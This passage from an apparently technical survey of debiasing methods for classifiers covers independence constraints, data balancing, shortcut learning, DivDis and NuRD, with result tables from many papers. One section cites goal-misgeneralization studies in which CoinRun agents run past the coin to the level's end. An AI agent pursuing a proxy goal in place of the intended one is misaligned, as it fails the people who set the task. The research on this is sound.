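Only the last constraint is right for these data. The domains contain different toys, so the signal varies with the domain, and a penalty that ignores the domain partly penalizes the signal. On the coloured digits, where the domains contain the same kinds of images, conditioning on the domain as well as the label raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

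All three wrong constraints still beat unconstrained training by 7 to 14 points. The weight of the penalty probably explains this. When the researchers raised the weight from 1 to 100, accuracy under the constraint that conditions only on the domain fell below 40%, while accuracy under the right constraint barely changed. In the example with shape and fur, the classifier likewise learned the shape rule under a moderate marginal penalty but became biased against fur under a strong one.

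Kaur and colleagues chose the settings for every method on validation images that followed the distribution of the test domain. This probably helped the wrong constraints, because it let the researchers find a weight at which a wrong constraint did little harm. A designer without such images could easily choose a weight that is too high. Every method's accuracy is also higher than a designer should expect without data from the deployment.

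To test Corollary 3.2, the researchers made artificial data with one bias variable. The signal is a number between 0 and 1, and the interval it falls in determines the label. Kaur and colleagues give these test accuracies on their conference poster, with both constraints applied within domains:

| How B relates to the label | Marginal constraint | Conditional constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes B | 29.7% | 94.1% |
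| A common cause links them | 62.4% | 56.0% |

On data where selection creates the link, the conditional constraint did better again. Neither constraint is better in every case, as the corollary predicts. The wrong choice loses 64 points in one case but only 6 in the other.

The second row weakly supports the marginal constraint. According to the paper, the common cause raises the label by one in 22.5% of the training cases and in none of the test cases. This changes P(Y | S), which the theorem assumes stays fixed. The unraised label is the most common one at every value of the signal, so a classifier that learned to use only the signal would be right in nearly all test cases, far more than 62.4%.

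### The same data can call for opposite treatment

To use the adaptive method, someone must specify how each bias variable came to be linked to the label, which can be hard even for a familiar dataset. In a satellite image dataset that Kaur and colleagues discuss, the label is the type of land use and the bias variable is the region. Some regions are over-represented for some types because images of them were easier to collect. Kaur and colleagues attribute the link to a common cause, which calls for the marginal constraint. Because the link concerns which images entered the dataset, it could also be called selection, which calls for the conditional constraint. They reject that reading because nobody chose the images by their label.

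*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) argues that data alone cannot show which method is right. For any training set, there are opposing causal models that fit it equally well, and a method that is right under one can be wrong under another.

Two medical examples illustrate this. Older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease, so age predicts the diagnosis in a set of brain scans. In a set of skin images, race may predict the biopsy result because some groups have less access to dermatology clinics. In both datasets, the disease is more common in one group than in another, and the data aren't enough to distinguish the two causal structures.

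Suppose that in each dataset 60% of one group and 20% of the other have the disease, and that an image shows no clear sign either way. The best estimate from the training data is then 60% for a patient in the first group. If the groups differ in age, this is also the best estimate in the clinic, and a constraint that hides age makes the classifier worse. If they differ in access to care, and equal access would bring the rate to 20% in both groups, the same estimate is three times what it should be, and removing the information about access would help.

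A second pair of cases concerns how a disease looks. Breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a classifier should learn both appearances. A disease may also look different in two regions because doctors in one refer patients for ultrasound later. A classifier trained on those scans may rely on features of the local scanners and fail once referral policies change. Jones and colleagues doubt that training methods can correct this in general, and suggest collecting better data.

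Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased deployment and ask whether the causal path between the group and the label would remain. This goes further than the theorem of Kaur and colleagues, who assume that the classifier should ignore the bias variable and ask only which constraint achieves that. For Alzheimer's disease and age, there may be no appropriate constraint.

Jones and colleagues accept that a standard set of methods may still be possible in fields where datasets share a causal structure and the sources of bias are clear. Knowing how the data were collected can also rule out one of the stories, even when the data alone cannot.

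### How rankings change with the bias

If the right treatment depends on the kind of bias, the ranking of debiasing methods should change from one benchmark to another. Shrestha and colleagues found this in 2021, when they compared seven methods using the same network and the same tuning procedure on each dataset. The three tasks were hair colour in CelebA, answering questions about images in a dataset called GQA, and their own Biased MNIST. In Biased MNIST, seven variables, including background colour, texture and the digit's position, each match the digit 70% of the time. The table gives accuracy with all groups weighted equally for five of the eight models:

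| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group upweighting | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Group upweighting gives rare combinations of label and bias variable more weight in training. It gained seven points on CelebA, which has four such combinations, and lost 12 and 15 points on the other two datasets. Learning Not to Learn, the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues, enforces the marginal constraint and scored below unconstrained training on all three. Learning from Failure and spectral decoupling do not use bias labels. The first trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong, and the second penalises large output scores. The CelebA and GQA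 figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences there mean little.

The number of groups explains part of the pattern. On GQA, Learning Not to Learn scored 42.9% when the bias variable had two values and 10.7% when it had 133,328. On Biased MNIST, every method that uses bias labels scored below unconstrained training, even with all seven variables labelled. Those variables have ten values each, which gives ten million combinations, far more than there are images.

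Rankings also depend on how many examples carry the bias. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the magnitude of a bias from its prevalence. The magnitude is how far the label distribution among examples with a given value of B differs from the overall label distribution. The prevalence is the share of examples whose value of B has a magnitude above some threshold. In the usual benchmarks, the prevalence is 1 because every example has a biased value. With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is only 0.08 for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs, and 0.15 for the link between race and risk scores in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

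They then varied both quantities in coloured digits and tested methods that work without bias labels. These methods reweight examples and do not impose an independence constraint, so the results concern rankings in general and not the theorem. The table shows average accuracy on a balanced test set:

| Bias in the training data | No debiasing | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure, modified |
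|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Learning from Failure gained 11 points on the kind of data that most benchmarks use and lost more than 20 on every other kind. The method relies on the deliberately biased network learning only the bias. When most examples carry no biased value, that network learns the digits from them instead. It then classifies these examples correctly, so the method gives them little weight, although they are the best source of information about the signal.

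Kuang and colleagues modified the method by shuffling patches of the image before the biased network sees it, which destroys the digit's shape but leaves its colour. This removed nearly all of the harm. At low prevalence, the modified method did not beat unconstrained training on average accuracy. When the magnitude was high, however, it scored 90.6% on the images that contradict the bias, against 85.2% for unconstrained training.

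Networks trained on the same data can also use different biases, as Ravuru and Srivastava found in *UNMASK* (2026) for MNLI, the sentence-pair task. A language model proposed surface patterns, such as the word "never", and the researchers kept those that predicted a label. They then removed each pattern from sentences without changing the meaning and checked whether the prediction shifted. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six and ignored patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. In sentiment classification, the researchers found patterns that predicted the label but no evidence that the network used them, and debiasing against those patterns did not help.

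## What if the bias variable predicts the label almost perfectly?

The conditional constraint depends on exceptions to the link, such as cats with light fur. The rarer these exceptions are, the less of the bias it can remove. If there are none, the training data don't show whether the label refers to shape or to fur.

### What the training data cannot settle

Suppose every dog in the training set has light fur, every cat has dark fur, and shape identifies every animal. "Follow the shape" and "follow the fur" then predict the same label for every photograph, so they have the same error on the training set and on any held-out photographs of the same kind. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the general point that all classifiers whose expected error on the training distribution is below some small ε make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so more data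 from it gives no reason to prefer one over another. In practice, the network's tendency to learn simple features determines which rule it learns. This is why every method scored close to 60% on the cats-and-dogs sets with no exceptions.

If shape and fur also always agree at deployment, both rules make the same predictions, so no deployment error will reveal which one the classifier learned. The difference matters only once shape and fur stop agreeing, which can take a long time. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, and a machine trained on the old definition would have counted heart transplants as deaths.

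Collecting data from several places does not help if the link between the bias variable and the label is the same in all of them. Some methods do not need the bias variable to be specified, and search for features whose relation to the label is stable across hospitals or cameras. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach in a linear model with normally distributed variables. If the spurious features depend on the label in the same way everywhere, they are as stable as the signal, and no amount of data is enough to identify the signal. This holds even if the link is only partial. If the link differs between places, the amount of data needed falls with the square of the difference, as long as the differences expose every spurious feature. In one simulation, raising the difference from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of signal features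 the method found from 20% to 100%.

### A bound on what the representation can contain

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove a limit that also covers links with exceptions:

I(R; Y) ≤ I(R; B) + H(Y | B).

The last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once B is known. The inequality follows in two lines:

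1. I(R; Y) ≤ I(R; Y, B) = I(R; B) + I(R; Y | B), because R tells at least as much about Y and B together as about Y alone.
2. I(R; Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B) ≤ H(Y | B), because entropy is never negative.

If two labels are equally common, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. If fur matches the label 80% of the time in both groups, the uncertainty that remains once fur is known, H(Y | B), is 0.72 bits. It falls to 0.47 bits at 90%, 0.08 bits at 99% and zero at 100%. A representation with no information about fur can therefore contain at most 0.47 bits about the label when the match is 90%, and none when it is 100%.

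For a representation fully independent of B, the base-rate bound is stricter than the bound of Li and colleagues. When B matches the label 90% of the time, the base-rate bound limits accuracy to 60%, while the 0.47 bits allowed by Li and colleagues' bound would still permit 88%. Their bound is useful because it also limits how much information about the label a representation can contain when it keeps some information about B, and it applies however many values B and Y have.

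The bound holds for any joint distribution, but all three terms must come from the same one. Li and colleagues calculated H(Y | B) from training data, so their figures limit how much information R can contain about the label in that population. The same limit applies at deployment if the link remains, but if the link vanishes, H(Y | B) rises to 1 bit there and the bound no longer restricts anything.

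The bound also allows a classifier that ignores fur. Under a total link, a network that uses only shape has 1 bit of information about the label and 1 bit about fur, which satisfies the inequality with equality. The bound rules out an accurate representation that meets the marginal constraint.

### Where debiasing methods stop working

Li and colleagues tested existing debiasing methods on handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit has its own colour, with some random variation, while the test images are coloured at random. The smaller the variance of the colour in training, the better the colour predicts the digit. Earlier papers had reported results only for variances between 0.02 and 0.05, so Li and colleagues tested the range from 0.02 down to zero. They define a method's breaking point as the highest variance at which it no longer performs significantly better than a network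 with no debiasing.

| Method | How it works | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | penalises mutual information between separate representations of digit and colour | 0.002 |
| BackMI | penalises mutual information, which a neural network estimates | 0.007 |
| Learning Not to Learn | trains an adversary to predict colour | 0.009 |
| EnD | pushes apart the representations of images with the same colour | 0.012 |

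All four breaking points lie below the range used in the earlier papers. Learning Not to Learn and EnD perform about equally well within that range, so the usual test does not show which of them works better when the link is stronger. At zero variance, every method performs close to chance.

The researchers also removed all blond men and all women without blond hair from the CelebA training set, which left 89,754 portraits. On a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, a network with no debiasing recognised blond hair with 66.1% accuracy. It was right on about 98% of the portraits from the two groups it had trained on, blond women and men without blond hair, but on only 33.9% of those from the two removed groups. Six debiasing methods scored between 63.2% and 66.8% overall, and none exceeded 34% on the removed groups.

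The methods also removed almost no information about sex. The estimate of I(R; B) on the training set was 0.57 nats without debiasing and between 0.55 and 0.57 with it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But this measure cannot show whether a network relies on sex, because hair colour and sex are the same variable in this training set. Any representation contains equal information about both, so a network that used only hair colour would also reach 0.57. The low accuracy on portraits that contradict the link is better evidence of reliance on sex.

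On census data, where the task is to predict income and B is again sex, the classifiers relied almost entirely on B. When every record that contradicts the link between sex and income was removed from training, the unconstrained network classified only 1.2% of such test records correctly, and the best of the six methods classified 1.4% correctly.

When the researchers put exceptions back into the CelebA training set, the methods at first performed no better than the unconstrained network. They started to remove information about sex only after the share of exceptions passed a breaking point. Li and colleagues suggest that below this point the methods favour accuracy over the penalty, probably because their objectives weight it more heavily.

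### A shortcut can suppress the signal during training

A few exceptions are enough to show which feature the label refers to, but training may not use them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

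Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these values predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the bias variable, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

The theorem covers links that approach a total one as inputs get longer, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. The network trains on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. Its accuracy then tends to 100% on examples that fit the link and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens in two phases:

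1. The weights on the shortcut and on the signal both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with d.
2. The network soon classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. Those examples then barely change the weights, so the signal almost stops growing.

The theorem does not rule out that the network learns XOR with more training. In simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, several neurons learned the signal after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

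LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model of a single neuron, in which the signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of exceptions. Compared with 10% exceptions, this rate is about four times lower at 1% and about 29 times lower at 0.1%. Training may therefore need to be much longer when exceptions are rare, even when they are sufficient in principle.

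### Outside data and counterexamples

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *SABAF*, conclude from their bound that if B determines the label Y in the training set, a debiasing method needs a second population in which B does not determine Y. Their method first trains a filter, for which it can use outside images labelled for B but not for Y. When B is sex and Y is hair colour, the filter's encoder turns each portrait into a representation with as little information about sex as possible, and its decoder rebuilds the portrait with sex set to a neutral value. Further terms in the loss keep the rebuilt portrait close to the original. An ordinary classifier then learns hair colour from filtered versions of the biased training portraits.

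The table gives results for the CelebA training set without exceptions. FFHQ is a separate collection of face photographs.

| Method | Balanced test set | Portraits that contradict the link |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Filter, no outside data | 66.3% | 32.2% |
| Filter, with FFHQ faces | 71.5% | 47.2% |
| Filter, with computer-generated faces | 71.4% | 48.1% |

The filter improved results only when outside data was available, by about five points. When the classifier had the full CelebA training set, which includes 73,016 more portraits that contradict the link, the filter reached 89.8% without outside data. Labelled exceptions were therefore far more useful than outside faces without hair labels. In tests on coloured digits, the filter became less effective as the link in the outside data grew stronger.

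Other debiasing methods need labels for Y, which the biased classifier can supply for the outside faces. With these labels, the six earlier methods reached between 67.5% and 70.6%. But the labels partly reflect sex rather than hair colour, and *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) warns that such labels can spread errors through training. Its method instead minimises the error in the worst of several plausible deployment distributions. With very little unlabelled deployment data, it improved on unconstrained training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA.

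Mild counterexamples can be enough if they are common. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, reaching the coin and reaching the end are the same thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained this way often run past a coin placed elsewhere and go to the end. This happened less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins everywhere else too. Almost every one of those training levels was a mild counterexample, whereas exceptions in the XOR theorem are clear but very rare.

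### Learning several hypotheses and choosing one

Lee and colleagues accept that the training data fit several rules. Their method, DivDis, learns more than one and uses extra information to choose between them. It trains a network with shared features and two or more output layers, called heads:

1. Each head learns to predict the labels of the training data.
2. On unlabelled data from deployment, a penalty reduces the mutual information between the heads' predictions. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head and its exact opposite always disagree but use the same feature.
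3. A person labels a few of the deployment images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them.

The researchers removed every exception from the training sets of several benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, an earlier method, minimises the worst group's error during training.

| Task (bias variable) | No debiasing | Group DRO | DivDis |
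|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| MNLI (negation words) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis had unlabelled deployment data and 16 extra labels, which the other two methods lacked, so the table overstates its advantage. In a fairer comparison, ordinary training and a method that retrains only the last layer also used labelled deployment images. DivDis with four labels beat both of them with 128 labels. The diversity penalty was essential, because choosing between two independently trained networks reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds. On wavy hair, however, DivDis did worse than no debiasing.

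Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, has developed a similar approach called concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* tests it on pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations. An algorithm should learn both a classifier of expressions and a classifier of words, then ask a person about a picture that the two classifiers label differently.

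*CoinRun* (2023) applies the idea to the video game. The agent kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, with no information about the rewards there, and formed two candidate goals. One bit of outside information was enough to choose between them. A "prudent" version without that bit maximised the average of the two rewards. The choice may not always have one right answer, since Armstrong says in the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several.

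### Why the unlabelled data must break the link

DivDis can separate the shape rule from the fur rule only if the two disagree on some of the unlabelled photographs. Lee and colleagues treat two classifiers as the same if they give the same answers on all the unlabelled data, so under a fully persistent link the two rules count as one hypothesis. A person couldn't use these photographs to choose between the rules either, because both give the same answer for every animal.

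The penalty even works against the right pair of heads. Suppose one head reads shape perfectly, the other reads fur perfectly, and both labels are equally common. The mutual information between their predictions then depends on how often shape and fur agree in the unlabelled data:

| Shape and fur agree | Mutual information between the heads |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

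One bit is the highest possible value, so when the link persists fully, the pair of heads that the method should find gets the maximum penalty. The heads can lower this penalty only by giving different answers to photographs like those in the training set, which makes at least one head wrong.

A partial link causes a milder form of the same problem. At 90% agreement, the right pair of heads still has a penalty of 0.53 bits, and training favours heads that are less related than shape and fur are. This fits the results in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and Atanov, 2023), where the performance of such methods depended strongly on the distribution of the unlabelled data. Performance could drop considerably away from the best distribution, which differed between methods. Diversity alone was not enough, because the network's architecture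 and pretraining also mattered.

When the bias variable predicts the label almost perfectly, it is also harder to choose a head by labelling randomly chosen photographs. Lee and colleagues show that 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ² labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best head and the second best. If one head classifies perfectly by shape and the other perfectly by fur, Δ is the share of photographs on which they disagree. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 36 labels if they disagree on half of the photographs, but about 88,000 if they disagree on 1%. Labelling only the photographs on which the heads disagree avoids most of this work.

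A person can also choose a head without any deployment labels, by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on. Lee and colleagues tested this on images that combine a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck, and the heat maps for a single training image showed which head used the vehicle. But the two heads differed only because the unlabelled images contained digits and vehicles in new combinations.

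## Can balancing the training data do what a constraint cannot?

Balancing changes the data rather than the training objective. An engineer resamples or reweights the training examples until the bias variable B and the label Y are independent, then trains the classifier without a penalty. This is meant to keep the classifier from learning to use B, since B no longer predicts Y.

### How joint balancing works

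Joint balancing gives each example the weight

w(Y, B) = P(Y) · P(B) / P(Y, B).

This compares how common a combination of label and bias variable would be without the link with how common it is. Suppose a collection has 500 cats and 500 dogs, and fur matches the label 90% of the time:

| Group | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dogs | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Dark dogs | 50 | 5 | 250 |
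| Light cats | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Dark cats | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

In the weighted data, fur matches the label only half the time. If shape still matches the label 80% of the time, the best classifier for these data follows shape. This is also the best rule under the conditional constraint.

The weights make training noisier. The 100 exceptions carry half of the total weight, so an average over the weighted collection is about as precise as one over 360 equally weighted photographs. Instead of weighting, an engineer can copy the rare photographs or keep only 50 from each group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that this choice had a dramatic effect on accuracy in the worst-performing group on Waterbirds and CelebA. If a group is empty, none of these methods can balance the data.

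Balancing the labels alone does not remove their link to B, and it can make B less balanced. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, adapted here to cats and dogs. A quarter of the animals are dogs and the rest are cats. All of the dogs and a third of the cats have light fur, so half of all the animals do. After an engineer evens out the numbers of cats and dogs, two thirds of the animals have light fur.

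### When balancing is enough

Schrouff and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on jointly balanced data is risk-invariant under two conditions (Proposition 4.2):

- In the balanced data, the signal is independent of B among cases with the same label: S ⊥ B | Y.
- In the balanced data, the signal is sufficient: E[Y | X] = E[Y | S], so the rest of the input adds nothing once S is known.

The proof resembles the earlier one for anti-causal tasks. Balancing changes how common each combination of Y and B is, but not what the inputs within a combination look like. Under the first condition, S and Y therefore have the same joint distribution in the balanced data as in every deployment, so a classifier that uses only S has the same expected error everywhere.

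Corollary 4.3 restates the conditions for the original data, where S must be independent of B given Y, and the remaining features must be independent of S and Y together given B. Anti-causal tasks with a purely spurious link generally satisfy both conditions, but most causal tasks do not.

Schrouff and colleagues also conclude that the classifier has the lowest possible error in every deployment, but this does not follow. It has the lowest error on the balanced data, but another classifier may have lower error where the link remains. The cats and dogs example meets both conditions, yet at full link strength a classifier that follows fur is right 90% of the time, while one that follows shape is right only 80% of the time. The conclusion holds only if the comparison is limited to risk-invariant classifiers.

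### Why balancing does not delete an arrow

Balancing can change other relationships in the data besides the link it targets, so it is not in general equivalent to removing the cause of that link from the causal graph (Proposition 5.1). In a causal task with a common cause, S and B are independent in the original data because Y is a collider between them. The balancing weights depend on Y, so they can make S and B dependent.

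The earlier example of helpful reviews, where detail is the signal and tone is B, shows the effect. If half of the reviews are positive, joint balancing has these results:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, before balancing | 50% | 50% |
| Detailed, after balancing | 40% | 60% |
| Helpful, before balancing | 70% | 30% |
| Helpful, after balancing | 50% | 50% |

Balancing has removed the link between tone and helpfulness but created one between tone and detail. Tone also remains useful to a classifier, because 79% of the detailed positive reviews in the balanced data are helpful, compared with 70% of the detailed negative ones. Both conditions of Proposition 4.2 therefore fail.

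### Four experiments

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on four datasets:

- **Digits with coloured noise.** The task is to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. A strip of noise at the top is red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones, and blue otherwise.
- **Helpful reviews.** The task is to predict whether readers found an Amazon review helpful. B is one of two meaningless suffixes on common words, as in the experiment of Veitch and colleagues, and a common cause links it to the label.
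- **A second confounder.** The digits also carry a green cross whose position depends on the label. The researchers balanced the data for the noise but not for the cross.
- **Entangled noise.** The colour of the noise depends on both B and the label. One colour appears if the digit is high or B is 1, and the other appears only if neither is true.

The table gives accuracy on test data in which the label and the bias variable are not linked. The worst group, which scores 0%, must be a combination of label and bias variable, because overall accuracy is 67.2% and could be at most 50% if half of the data scored 0%.

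| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured noise | linked | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Coloured noise | jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Helpful reviews | only labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Helpful reviews | jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Second confounder | jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Entangled noise | jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well on the first dataset, which meets the conditions. On the reviews, it greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but raised overall accuracy by only 2.5 points. The last two experiments don't include a network trained on unbalanced data for comparison, so they show that bias can remain after balancing but not whether balancing reduced it.

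When there is a second confounder, the network can still use the cross, which predicted the label in the balanced training data. Its accuracy fell from 76.9% on data like this to 64.7% on data where the cross no longer followed the label.

The result for entangled noise has a different cause. In training, one colour appears only on low digits, so a network that classifies every image with that colour as "low" is always right about those images. In the test data, the colour depends on B alone, and high digits with that colour appear for the first time. The network probably misclassified all of them. But this test changes how the label and B appear in the image, which the theory holds fixed. If images were still produced as in training, the colour would remain useful however strongly the label and B were linked.

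The disease that leaves a mark on X-rays only in men is a similar case. The conditional constraint prevents a classifier from using the mark, but a classifier trained on balanced data does use it. Balancing can therefore keep a useful entangled feature that a constraint would discard.

The classifier's probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in the balanced data are ill. A third of the patients without the mark are ill, so the classifier gives each of them a risk of one third. Its average estimate is two thirds for men and one third for women, although the true rate is one half in both groups. If all the ill patients at deployment were women, nobody would have the mark and the classifier would give everyone a risk of one third. An estimate of one half for everyone would be more accurate.

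### Combining balancing with a penalty

Schrouff and colleagues added an MMD penalty for the conditional constraint to the three experiments on digits, again training on balanced data. The penalty made little difference with ordinary coloured noise, where balancing had already worked. With entangled noise, a moderate penalty markedly improved performance on the worst group and brought accuracy on the test data close to accuracy on the training data.

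With a second confounder, the penalty made the results worse, and accuracy on the worst group fell to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the network came to rely on the cross alone. This does not follow from their causal graph, where the digit's shape depends only on the label and so satisfies the conditional constraint, while the cross is linked to the noise colour even among digits with the same label. The penalty should therefore discourage use of the cross more than use of the shape. The failure may come from how the penalty affected training rather than from which solutions the constraint allows.

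In a causal task, balancing the data first can make a marginal penalty work less well. Before balancing, the rule "detailed means helpful" satisfies the marginal constraint. After balancing, it labels 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones helpful, so the penalty pushes the classifier away from detail, the signal it should use. In the Amazon reviews experiment, a medium or strong marginal penalty on the original data kept accuracy nearly constant as the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed. On balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more, and accuracy was lower overall. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty without balancing for such tasks.

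In an anti-causal task, balancing makes the marginal penalty safe. A classifier based on shape predicts "dog" for 74% of the light-furred animals and 26% of the dark-furred ones in the original collection, but for 50% of each in the balanced one. Makar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies the marginal constraint exactly in the balanced population. The penalty then excludes only classifiers the designer does not want, and it reduces the extra noise from the weights. Makar and colleagues also show that the same penalty produces inaccurate models without the weights.

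Balancing can be a precondition for another kind of penalty. Invariant learning methods split the data into groups and require P(Y | R), the probability of the label given the representation, to be the same in each. In the unbalanced collection, an animal with a dog-like shape is a dog 97% of the time if its fur is light but only 31% of the time if it is dark, so shape violates the requirement. After balancing, the figure is 80% for both colours, and shape meets it. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that if the proportions of the labels differ between groups, a predictor that meets this requirement cannot satisfy the conditional constraint unless it is a perfect classifier. Their method reweights the labels within each group before applying the penalty.

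### Can a designer tell the failures apart?

When bias remains after balancing, the designer usually has no causal graph to explain it. Schrouff and colleagues tried to diagnose the cause on the CelebA hair-colour task, with perceived gender as B. They assumed that the task is anti-causal and considered three explanations: a poor representation, entangled features or another confounder. The table gives results on balanced test data. The gap is the average difference between the classifier's outputs for men and women with the same label.

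| Training | Accuracy | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data, conditional penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Pretraining improves the representation but barely reduced the gap, so the researchers looked for another explanation. They trained with a conditional penalty on the original data. In the digit experiments, this kind of penalty had helped with entangled noise but harmed the worst group when there was a second confounder. It harmed the worst group here too, so they concluded that there was probably another confounder.

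This diagnosis is weak. A gap of 0.001 means the network treated men and women with the same hair colour almost identically. If it was wrong about most people in one group, it was probably also wrong about most people of the other gender with the same hair colour. A penalty strong enough to make the network give nearly everyone the same answer would produce this pattern without any confounder. Accuracy on the worst group also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points, and none of the other recorded attributes stood out as the missing confounder.

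Whether a group's share of the training data matters may depend on the representation. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on datasets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source. The effect was larger when the groups' representations were further apart. They also prove that if only the last layer is retrained and the groups' representations are nearly the same within each label, changing the groups' shares can only slightly change one group's accuracy relative to the other's. Requiring the representations to be nearly the same within each label is an approximate form of the conditional constraint.

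### A remedy for entangled features

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, propose a method for data in which features mix the label with the bias variable. One of their examples has two such features:

x₁ = Y − B + noise, and x₂ = Y + B + noise.

The noise in x₂ is smaller. Even when Y and B are independent, the best predictor therefore gives x₂ more weight, and B does not cancel. With their noise levels, the prediction is

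(x₁ + 2x₂)/5 = (3Y + B + noise)/5.

If B averages −3Y at deployment, the Y and B terms cancel on average and the prediction contains no information about the label. If the link is even more negative, the prediction is negatively correlated with the label. The sum x₁ + x₂ avoids this because it equals 2Y plus noise, with no B term.

To find such combinations in general, Puli and colleagues look for a representation that satisfies Y ⊥ B | R in the balanced data. This condition rules out a classifier that depends on a mixture of Y and B, because knowing B would help to interpret the mixture and improve the prediction. They prove that a predictor built on any such representation does at least as well as one that ignores the input, however the link between Y and B changes. They also show that if one of these representations makes all the others redundant once B is known, it is the best of them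 in every deployment. A designer can then find an equally good one by choosing whichever of these representations has the most information about the label in the balanced data.

The method, nuisance-randomized distillation or NuRD, has two steps:

1. **Balance the data.** A model estimates P(Y | B), and each example gets the weight P(Y)/P(Y | B), which equals the joint balancing weight. The model must not have trained on the examples that it weights. If it had memorised their labels, it would assign each a probability of 1, and the weights would leave the link in place.
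2. **Train with a penalty.** The classifier learns from the balanced data while a penalty reduces the mutual information between B and the pair (R, Y).

A variant of the first step generates new images instead of reweighting existing ones.

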